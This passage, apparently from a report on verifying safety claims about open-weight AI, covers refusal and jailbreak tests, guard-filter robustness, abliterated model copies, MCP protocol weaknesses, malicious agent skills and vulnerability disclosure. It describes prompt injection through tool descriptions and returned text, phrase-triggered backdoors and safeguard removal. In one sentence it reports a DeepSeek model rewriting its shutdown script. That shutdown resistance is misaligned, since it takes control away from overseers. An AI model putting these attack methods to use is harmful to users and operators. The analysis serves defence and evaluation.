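Under either wording, the developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, so a model can meet the definition without reaching Class I. An outsider could read how the developer filtered the data, but could not search the full dataset to check whether the filter worked.

### What a failed refutation is worth

Suppose a developer says its filter blocks a certain kind of attack. One such attack that gets through refutes the claim, and anyone who has the filter can look for one. But if an outsider looks and doesn't find one, the claim could still be false, because an attack they didn't try might work.

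A claim about a rate is easier to support. If a model refuses all of 30 randomly chosen requests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in ten requests of that kind. This result is less reassuring against attackers, who don't choose requests at random and will repeat whatever works.

Users often have even less to go on, because all they know is that the model is public and nobody has published a refutation. As with a library that has no listed vulnerabilities, that may only mean that nobody looked. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, *t* the probability that somebody has seriously tested it, and *d* the probability that a serious test would expose a false claim and lead to a published refutation. If no refutation has appeared, the probability that the claim is false becomes

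*p*(1 − *td*) / (1 − *ptd*)

Suppose a user thinks a safety claim has a 50% chance of being false, then learns that nobody has reported a problem. If there is a 20% chance that somebody tested the claim, and such a test had a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, the probability that it is false only falls to 47%. If the user knows that somebody ran a test with a 90% chance of exposing a false claim, the probability falls to 9%. Openness makes such a test possible, but nearly all the reassurance comes from knowing that somebody did it well.

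*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a test result can depend on the number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success, and might then have reported that the model could not complete the attack. The institutes call their assessment preliminary, and they ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

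### "This model refuses dangerous requests"

In 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The company had reported no test results for its safeguards.

The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. They sent each request as written, then again with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. For each model, they used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with and without the jailbreak. The testers also gave it ten longer tasks that required developing working attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and it never refused. The claim that GLM-5.2 refuses dangerous requests therefore mostly holds for requests that sound malicious, but not for similar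 work described in neutral terms.

CAISI found a similar difference between weak and strong attempts when it tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 through text in emails or documents. None of 31 public attacks worked. CAISI then had an automated system keep devising new ones, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

CAISI tested the US models with their providers' extra filters on, and the Chinese models without any. That is the right comparison for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines and add no filter. It is less useful for judging Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI also calls its safeguard results a lower bound on misuse, because its testers only wrote prompts, while someone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

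### "This filter blocks attacks"

Qwen3Guard is a family of open safety filters from Alibaba. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest version an average F1 score of 90.0 out of 100 for detecting harmful English prompts, the best in its comparison. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The filter has a strict mode, which treats borderline prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The average uses the better mode's score on each of the seven test sets, as disclosed in a note under the scores. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival filter, PolyGuard. Switching modes is defensible if the test sets use different standards for what counts as unsafe, but a company has to choose a mode before it knows what its users will type.

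*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested this filter and nine other open ones on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public collections, but Young created 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as research or company business. A filter scored a point for blocking a harmful prompt or allowing a harmless one.

| Filter | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
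|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The filter that scored best on public prompts had the largest drop on new ones. It may have been trained on the public prompts, or the new ones may be harder. Young acknowledges that the test cannot show which explanation is correct.

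The new prompts also have weaknesses as a test. Young designed them in styles expected to succeed, and some labels are debatable. For example, one prompt that filters miss is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which a sensible filter might allow. The counts for the five sources of prompts add up to 1,545, not 1,445, so the exact mix is unclear. Even so, a 57-point drop is too large to ignore, and Alibaba's 90.0 is a poor guide to how the filter will handle unfamiliar attacks.

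Young recommends judging filters mainly by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. That seems a mistake, because a filter that does badly on both old and new prompts can also have a small drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop but was right only about half the time. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes writing the harmful material it was supposed to block.

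The test setup can also change a score. When Young varied only the instructions given to another filter, ShieldGemma-2B, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a score depends on the system, the testing software, the effort spent on getting good answers, the sample of questions, and whether those questions were in the system's training data. A difference in any of these could explain why an outsider's score doesn't match the publisher's.

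Filters can also fail by blocking too much. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested how eleven open-weight prompt-injection filters handle legal contracts, which are full of legitimate commands. Nobody had published a false-alarm rate for this use.

Two filters flagged all 510 ordinary public contracts. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, but it was no better than chance at telling a contract with a planted instruction from the same contract without it. The second version of Protect AI's filter flagged 42.6% of the harmless contracts, compared with 2.4% for the first version. But while the first version detected three of four blunt malicious instructions on their own, it flagged only 2% of the contracts in which the researchers had hidden those three.

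### Repeating a test on the same file

The strongest argument for openness is that independent testers can all examine the same model. If two of them disagree, a third can download the same weights and find out why. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions, repeatable attack procedures and community review among the potential benefits of openness.

A disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how open weights can make a claim checkable. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as leading US models released some two months earlier. CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. CAISI had downloaded the weights and first reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to make sure that it was running the model properly. The dispute was therefore largely about which tests to use. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and two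 of them use questions that are not public.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (partly private set) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% |

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 gave a similar result. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. These tests measure ability, not safety, but a publisher can choose flattering safety tests in the same way.

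Readers may wonder whether CAISI, a US government agency, is fair to Chinese companies. Anyone with enough computing power can check its results on the public tests by rerunning them on the same weights. They cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI keeps private because a test loses value once models have trained on its questions, so they have to trust CAISI's results. A tester could reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the questions first and the questions later, as Anthropic does with the flaws its models find.

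To measure what the closed US models could do, CAISI used versions with the providers' outer safeguards disabled, which ordinary outsiders cannot get.

A model file that never changes is easier to test, but flaws found after release are harder to fix. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people already have copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight releases in general.

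### Modified copies

Like an audit, a test of a model covers only one version, and popular open models soon have many altered versions. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". These tags mean somebody has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration finds and disables the small part of a model's internal machinery that determines whether it refuses a request.

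The count relies on tags, so it probably includes several versions of some models and misses altered copies that have no tag. The models it includes are also not necessarily malicious. The developer of one removal tool says the tool merely turns a model into an "answering machine".

An altered copy of a model can keep the original's name in its title but none of its refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests, but that is no evidence about an abliterated copy, which has been altered to stop it refusing. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its restrictions had been removed. Uploaders' claims about their copies need checking too. One uploader says that an altered GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, but that figure comes from the uploader's own tests.

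Well-meant changes can also undo a safety result. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can bring out harmful behaviour, and that anyone running a model can switch off a separate filter. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as a change to the model's training data or tools. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents would be wise to repeat them too.

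Claims about what a model never learned may hold up better in modified copies than claims about what it refuses, because removing the refusals does not supply the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that removing dangerous biology from the training data has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of it, though a similar attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. But outsiders can't confirm that the developer removed the material without the training data, which most open-weight releases don't include.

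Developers can also test for the worst case before release. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a fully open model, the developers make an abliterated version of each candidate and give outside evaluators access to it, so the evaluators can see what the model can do when it no longer refuses. The developers keep the criteria for their own manual tests private because the criteria could help people misuse the model, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests exactly.

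### "This is the system we run in production"

Even a thorough test of published weights cannot establish what a company runs on its own servers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a compressed format because that "seems to be" the version Z.ai serves to users, and it warned that Z.ai's service might give different results.

A provider's filters can make a large difference to how a model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did this 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A company that read only the second figure and then downloaded the weights would underestimate the risk of running the model without the filters. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model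 as a service and for releasing its weights.

Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, discusses the same problem for closed models. Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, points out that a developer may invite outside auditors and publish their results, but other people cannot confirm that the auditors tested the system now in use or that the published transcript is complete. Because a provider can also replace a closed model without notice, Tang proposes three steps:

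1. The developer includes a hash in the name of each version it puts into service, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output. Others can then replay a test and compare the answers.
2. The developer runs its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of what ran there. The record includes the full transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
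3. The developer deposits an exact copy of the system and commits in advance to a time for making it public, such as when public models already exceed it on every risk that the developer tracks. People can then check the hash and the old transcripts.

Before the copy becomes public, the developer could also supply zero-knowledge proofs. These prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced a particular output.

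The hash in the first step is only a statement by the developer until somebody can compare it with the file. A dishonest developer could run the tested model for questions recognised as tests and another model the rest of the time. The third step makes this riskier for the developer, because any user who saved a conversation could replay it later and find that the answers don't match. But that check might come years after the harm. The second step depends on the maker of the processor, and none of the steps would make a weak test stronger.

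The hash would also have to cover the whole system. If it covered only the weights, a developer could change the filter or the standing instructions without changing the model's name.

Tang's proposal would be easier to carry out for open-weight models, because the weights are already public. A provider that hosts GLM-5.2 could publish the hash of the weights, the settings and the standing instructions, and run the model so that its answers are repeatable. A customer with suitable hardware could then replay some of its own conversations on the downloaded weights the same day.

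## How secure are openly published agent protocols and shared agent skills?

The company's chatbot also relies on a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and published as an open specification.

A protocol specification defines which messages programs send each other and how they should handle them. A specification review covers only the design, whereas a program audit covers the code that people will run. Each developer who follows the specification then writes a new program, which may contain new mistakes or leave out optional safeguards. A mistake in the design affects everyone who follows it, and experts can miss it, as they did for two years with HAWK.

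Many developers build on the official software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries that handle the protocol's messages. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, so how these libraries behave affects a great many products.

### One tool call

Suppose an employee asks the chatbot, "How many days of leave do I have left?" The company has connected the chatbot's MCP client, the part that talks to tool servers, to a server that reads personnel records.

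1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server replies with each tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects.
2. The client passes this list to the model, which picks the leave tool and fills in the employee's number.
3. The client may ask the employee to approve the call.
4. The client sends the request, with a credential if the server requires one.
5. The server looks up the record and returns some text. The client adds the text to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

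In the Model Context Protocol specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. The table gives the main rules in the version of 28 July 2026, from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), *Authorization* (2026) and *Overview* (2026).

| What is trusted | Required | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
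| The server's identity | No check of the name a server gives itself | Not using that name for security decisions |
| The tool's description | Clients treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server | Showing users which tools the model can use |
| The user's consent | Nothing | Confirmation prompts, and a person who can refuse a call |
| The credentials | Servers that use MCP's authorization rules accept only tokens issued for them | Using those rules at all |
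| The returned text | Servers sanitise it | Clients check it before the model reads it |

The names of servers and clients are "self-reported by the sender and are not verified by the protocol". Over the web, ordinary encryption can confirm that the client has reached a particular domain, but not that the people running it are honest. A listing in a server registry may not help much either. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers got a malicious test entry into nine of 11 MCP registries.

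The rule about descriptions covers only annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour that a client can ignore. The client can't ignore the tool's description, because the model needs it to choose a tool. A dishonest server could use the description to tell the model to first read a file of passwords and include the contents in its request. The server can also change its list of tools later. It should notify clients that have asked to be notified, but the rules for tools don't require the user to approve the new list.

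The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends human oversight of tool calls but does not require it, stating that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop". Its introduction states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but that "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words their binding meaning only in capitals. The page also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server cannot detect whether anyone clicked a button to give consent. A strict rule might also do little good if employees had to approve dozens of calls a day and stopped reading them.

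The strictest rules are about credentials. They are based on OAuth, a common system in which a user gives a program a limited-access token instead of a password. A server must check that each token was issued for it, and must not pass on tokens meant for other servers. So if someone stole the employee's token for a calendar server and sent it to the personnel server, the personnel server should reject it. But authorization "is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". Servers must have "proper access controls", and the developer decides what counts as proper.

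Returned text is probably the hardest to make safe. The required protection is on the server, so it doesn't help if the server is malicious, and the client's own check is only recommended. A server that isn't malicious can also return dangerous text. If somebody had typed an instruction to the model into the comments on a leave record, the server would have to detect it among ordinary sentences. The prompt-injection filters that Heimann and colleagues tried on contracts were bad at detecting instructions hidden in ordinary text.

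### Who writes the rules, and who checks them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now belongs to a legal entity of the Linux Foundation, and its specification is under the Apache 2.0 licence. Under its published governance rules, core maintainers vote on proposals every two weeks, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision. Seats belong to individuals, not companies. One lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky, works at Anthropic and co-wrote the authorization rules, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

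Anyone can propose a change to Model Context Protocol through the process described in its *SEP Guidelines*. The author normally has to persuade one of the project's working groups to sponsor the proposal and has to build a working prototype. The core maintainers then judge the proposal on its prototype, its benefit to users, the support it has, and its fit with the project's plans and design principles.

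These criteria do not include a security review. The author must describe the security implications, even if only to state that there are none, and anyone can publicly challenge that description. The project also has a security interest group, but interest groups discuss problems and do not approve changes.

Most changes to the protocol's behaviour also need tests before they become final. Each MUST and SHOULD in the proposal has to correspond to a test or a documented exception. The tests are a good way to check whether a program follows the rules, but they don't show that the rules are safe. Recommendations on how to harden implementations don't need tests.

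The protocol has had some outside review. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) analysed the June 2025 version and the then-latest version, and proposed defences for each type of threat. Anthropic was among the coalition's founding sponsors, so the review was not fully independent. The review came out in March, before the July revision changed much of the design.

That revision removed sessions, which had let a server remember a client from one request to the next. Akamai, a network security company, credits the new version with ending session hijacking, but warns that developers now have to build important protections themselves. For example, a shopping server might give each customer's basket a code and expect the client to send it back with every request. If the server doesn't check who is asking, anyone who learns a code can open that customer's basket. The specification recommends this check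 only in non-binding guidance.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists a new protection for logins. When a user approves access, the client receives a reply from an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. An attacker might try to pass off another server's reply as genuine. The client must now check the sending server's name if the reply includes it, but servers are only advised to include it. If a server neither includes its name nor announces that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The project expects to require the name in a later version.

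Published servers do not update themselves when MCP's authentication rules change. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. More changes are likely, since Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list agent identity and security for large organisations among MCP's priorities in *The New MCP Roadmap*.

### What researchers found in public servers

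Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested MCP servers running on the public internet in July 2026. More than 21,000 were detectable. Padilla confirmed 640 as production servers, tested 414 of those while they ran, and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker run database commands, and others let an attacker make a server request data from the internal service where its cloud provider keeps settings and credentials. At most about one in six of the tested servers had a vulnerability, since some may have had several.

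Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth. Some of these may have had another form of access control, and a server that only gives out weather forecasts may not need one. Padilla counted 687 tools on the confirmed servers that could run operating-system commands without access controls. This is more worrying, although a few servers may account for many of these tools.

Within three days, 41.6% of the confirmed servers had disappeared. Padilla takes this as a sign that people deploy servers quickly and without security review. Some may have been short experiments, and others may have moved to a new address. Either way, a test result for such a server soon becomes useless, and whoever finds a flaw may have nobody to report it to. The study also can't show how safe servers inside company networks are, because outsiders cannot reach them.

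Other researchers have started from published vulnerability records. Relevant records are hard to identify, partly because "MCP" has other meanings. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 CVE records and confirmed only 24 as MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) began with 116 and kept 35 that affected open-source servers. Adding advisories and problem reports from 100 GitHub projects brought its total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Neither study gives the share of servers with flaws, because the researchers set out to collect known flaws.

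Most of the 24 vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity, and they affected clients and SDKs as well as servers. The main types are familiar from ordinary software. In command injection, for example, an attacker's input becomes part of a command that the server runs, and in path traversal, a request makes the server open a file outside the permitted folder. Reviewers and scanning tools have looked for such mistakes for decades, so code review should work well on this part of an AI system.

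It is less useful against malicious servers, especially those that run on the attacker's own machines, where users cannot read the code. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers built malicious servers for twelve categories of attack. They found that the servers took few resources to build and were hard to detect.

### Design flaw or expected behaviour?

A client can also run a tool server on the same computer. The client starts the server by running a command from its own settings, then exchanges text with it. In MCP, this arrangement is called stdio. The command can be anything, so an attacker who can change it can run any program with the client's permissions.

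In April 2026, OX Security called this a design flaw in MCP. Its researchers listed ten affected products, including the gateway LiteLLM, where a logged-in user could run commands on the server. In the coding tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could run commands without the user clicking anything. Three of the ten products, including LiteLLM, had fixed the problem. The researchers argued that so many developers had made the same mistake because the official SDKs pass commands along unchecked. They wanted the SDKs to run only commands from an approved list or a fixed manifest, which would protect every product built on them.

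According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), OX had raised the issue repeatedly since November 2025, and Anthropic declined to change the design because the behaviour was "expected". OX says Anthropic considers the arrangement a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the setting. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy similarly does not count attacks between a client and its local server as vulnerabilities. The client starts the server itself, and both may run with the same permissions, so the SDK does not protect one from the other.

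Cantina, another security firm, notes that the specification openly describes starting a program in this way. This becomes dangerous when a product lets a model, a user or an editable file influence the command.

Anthropic is right that a feature for starting programs has to start programs. OX's proposed remedy also has limits. Upsonic, one of the ten products on OX's list, already had a list of approved commands, and the researchers got around it with the options of `npx` and `npm`, standard tools that can download and run other software. But since ten products had the same kind of flaw, it seems unwise to rely on every developer to avoid it. A safer default in the SDKs would probably have prevented some of these flaws, even if determined attackers could get past it.

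OX's figure of "up to 200,000" vulnerable servers is an upper estimate, and a server is at risk only if untrusted input can reach the setting. OX also sells a product that detects the problem.

### Agent skills

A tool server gives an agent new actions, while a skill gives it instructions for doing a job. The instructions are in plain language, such as "to prepare the monthly report, first export the sales table", and are stored in a text file usually called `SKILL.md`. The agent reads this file when a task calls for it. A skill is a small package built around that file, and it may also include scripts. An optional extension to MCP now lets tool servers supply skills too.

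ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, the open-source agent. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, says these skills have broad access to the user's system. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

The best-defined measurement is an audit by the company Koi Security of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills, or about 12%, The Next Web reports. A single operation was responsible for 335 of them, and without it the share would have been about 0.2%.

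Acronis, another security company, found 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports that 334 of them came from one account, hightower6eu, and 199 from another, together 93% of the total. The Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 from 12 accounts, including 677 from one account. These totals differ too much to be a good guide to how common malicious skills are at any given time, but they do show that a few people could fill a registry with hundreds of them.

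Snyk's finding that 36% of agent skills contain security flaws also includes mistakes by honest authors.

Even popular skills on the ClawHub registry could be malicious. OpenSourceMalware, a project that tracks malicious packages, found that one publisher's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads and were among the most downloaded there. Some had names such as "clawwhub" and "cllawhub", which would catch people who mistyped "ClawHub".

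### Why scanners miss a bad skill

Virus scanners and code scanners could detect early malicious skills because the attackers put disguised commands in the `SKILL.md` file. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes how the attackers then moved the malware out of the skills. More than 40 skills from two accounts told users to visit a convincing website and download malware presented as a tool called "OpenClawCLI". The skills themselves contained only text and a link.

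"Download the helper program from this page and run it" could appear in any honest installation guide. Whether it is harmful depends on what the link leads to, which an attacker can change after the skill has been scanned. The attacker can also reword the instruction endlessly, so blocking one version achieves little. Some instructions are harmful only in context, such as "Send a copy of each report to this address", which is useful in a backup skill but steals data in another. A language model could judge the meaning of an instruction better than a pattern search can, but it would still need information about what the user wanted and who owned the address.

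These attacks rely on tricking people into downloading files with malicious content, according to SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution*. They do not require a flaw in the agent. A review of OpenClaw's code would not reveal the problem, because an agent that follows a skill's instructions is working as intended.

ClawHub tightened its checks after researchers published the first findings in February 2026. It now screens skills with VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, and a tool called ClawScan, and blocks downloads of skills that they flag as malicious. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, two of which installed programs that steal passwords and other data from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

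Five is far fewer than the hundreds found earlier, which suggests that the screening helps, although Unit 42 may have missed others. Limits on what the agent can do work however an attacker words the instruction, so they are more dependable than screening in that respect. An agent that cannot run downloaded programs cannot install the fake tool, but a person who follows the same instructions still can.

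## What happens when somebody finds a flaw?

A registry can deal with a malicious skill by deleting it and banning the account. An honest mistake in a useful component takes more work, because somebody has to fix it and users have to install the fix. For ordinary software, researchers and maintainers have developed a routine for this, called coordinated disclosure, over about thirty years. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, and they make it public only after the maintainer has fixed it.

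### A flaw in a library

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious document can run code through an open-source library that extracts text. The report would normally go through six steps:

1. The researcher sends the maintainer a private description and a document that triggers the flaw. If the project has no security policy, the researcher may need help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to the right people.
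2. The maintainer opens the document with the current version, sees the code run, and checks which older versions behave the same way.
3. The maintainer writes a fix during an embargo, a period of often up to 90 days in which both sides keep the flaw secret.
4. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may issue CVEs, gives the flaw a number.
5. The maintainer releases a fixed version and an advisory that lists the affected ones, and the CNA publishes the CVE record.
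6. Users' scanning tools match the record against the packages they have installed, and the users update.

Only the steps involving CVEs have common rules, which the CVE Program sets out in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The CNA with the most suitable scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA does not reply within 72 hours, the programme must decide whether the flaw qualifies and, if it does, find another CNA. A flaw can get a number even if nobody has fixed it.

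Keeping a flaw secret helps only while attackers don't know about it. When attackers published versions of Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, that contained hidden cryptocurrency miners, users warned others publicly on GitHub. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the main discussion had more than 150 interactions and helped people work out what had happened and protect themselves. If the problem had been reported privately, other users would have kept installing the malicious versions.

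### The same steps for a model

Suppose a researcher is running a volunteer's compressed copy of somebody else's fine-tuned model and finds that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The behaviour could come from the original developer, the person who fine-tuned the model or the person who compressed it, so it isn't clear whom to contact. Trying the phrase on the original weights might narrow this down, though the result would be misleading if those weights contained a backdoor that appears only after compression.

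Confirming the flaw is also harder in a model than in a library. A tester can check whether a library runs the attacker's code, but a model might write insecure code in six attempts out of ten, and a model nobody has tampered with sometimes does so too. The developer may also reply that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that this reply is usually right. If an application passes an attacker's query straight to a database, the flaw is in the application, because the database worked as designed. Similarly, a model that follows a malicious prompt is working normally, and the surrounding application should have controlled access or checked the prompt. NVIDIA adds that almost any model is open to such attacks, so a CVE for one of them would give its users nothing specific to fix. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned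 weights, because people can track and avoid the specific file. The insecure-code model would qualify if somebody could show that its behaviour was deliberate, which is often the hardest part to prove.

Microsoft (2023) classifies a prompt injection as a vulnerability if it makes the model perform a completely different task, but not if it only adds irrelevant information. This may be compatible with NVIDIA's position, since the CVE could still be for the product that lets injected text take over its model.

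The CVE Program does not exclude AI models. CNAs must not accept or refuse a case solely because the technology is AI. But under the program's rules, they should not count a way around an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A jailbreak that gets past a safety filter would therefore probably not get a CVE.

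Even if everyone agrees about the flaw, there may be no patch. The maintainer of a library can change a few lines without touching the rest, but a model's developer has to train the model further or start again, and the new weights may behave differently on unrelated tasks. The company with the in-house chatbot would have to repeat its tests before switching. It could block the trigger phrase in the meantime, but that works only if it knows every phrase that sets off the behaviour. In a sample of 753 security discussions about AI projects, Nguyen and colleagues found that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect.

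Derived models complicate both CVE numbering and repair. Products that share vulnerable code must share one CVE, but if a CNA is unsure whether they do, it should issue separate ones. Fine-tuning changes many of a model's weights and may still leave a backdoor working, so it is hard to say whether the original and fine-tuned models share anything like vulnerable code. A cautious CNA could end up issuing a separate CVE for every derivative.

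Nguyen and colleagues counted 419 models that people had fine-tuned from the flagged ones, as well as 185 software packages and more than 1,200 hosted applications that used the flagged models. The flagged sentiment classifier alone was in 82 hosted applications, and five code repositories shipped it inside ready-to-run software images. Most of these problems are probably easier to fix than a backdoor, since somebody can save the same weights in a safer file format. But fixing the original doesn't change the copies, so each person who made a copy has to fix it too.

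### Downloaded models stay in use

Copies of a malicious model can remain available after a hub disables the original. After Hugging Face disabled the malicious models of November 2026, a copy named `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber` remained on Ollama and had 173 downloads by 29 November, KIberblick reports. Hugging Face cannot delete files from Ollama's library, and neither company can delete them from users' disks.

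The hubs could share the hashes of known malicious files. That would have caught the identical copy on Ollama, but anyone can change a file's hash by changing one byte. Hubs also can't reliably warn people who already have a bad model, because they let people download most public models without an account.

Users therefore have to search for the file themselves. KIberblick advises them to look on servers, in model caches and in internal registries, and to use hashes to find renamed copies. They should stop using any copy they find, but keep it until they know whether investigators need it as evidence. The same advice applies to people who downloaded Mir2k's models before the attacker added the trigger.

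Ordinary vulnerability scanners may not help, because a scanner that relies on CVE records will not recognise a malicious model that has none. CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, but they may issue a CVE for a legitimate product that somebody has modified to make it malicious. LiteLLM 1.107.0 fits that exception well. A stranger's altered copy of Qwen is a less obvious case.

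### ShadowRay

People can also disagree about flaws in ordinary code. Ray, an open-source framework developed by Anyscale, spreads AI work across a group of machines. In 2023 researchers from several organisations reported five vulnerabilities in it. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, later known as ShadowRay. Ray accepted jobs over the network without requiring a password, so anyone who could reach it could make it run any program. TechTarget reported that the flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

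Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* explains why the company left this unfixed. Ray exists to run its users' code. Anyscale puts the security boundary outside the cluster, so the operator has to keep untrusted machines out, and anyone let in is supposed to be able to run code. Anyscale therefore did not consider the missing password "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

This design makes sense for a closed network, but many operators did not keep their networks closed. In March 2024, *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, from the security company Oligo, reported that attackers were using the open interface, which let them take over the servers' computing power and reach sensitive data. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes later attacks that built a self-spreading network of hijacked machines, and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at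 more than 230,000. Exposed servers are not necessarily compromised, but the figure suggests that a warning in the documentation had not been enough.

Ray eventually added a password-like token in version 2.52.0, but operators must turn it on. On 26 November 2025 VulnCheck, a company that issues CVEs, assigned a new one because the token was off by default. The CVE Program had it withdrawn six days later. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons: the report was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and it conflicted with the existing CVE, which NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marks as disputed.

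Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakened the argument that a closed network is enough. It affected developers running Ray on their own computers. In an attack called rebinding, a malicious web page tricks the browser into treating the developer's machine as part of the attacker's website, so the page can send requests to Ray from a trusted computer. Anyscale's *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV What You Need to Know* recommends using the token in development as well as production, because the malicious page cannot read or guess it. Anyscale still described the token as opt-in, although the withdrawn CVE record mentioned a plan to turn it on by default.

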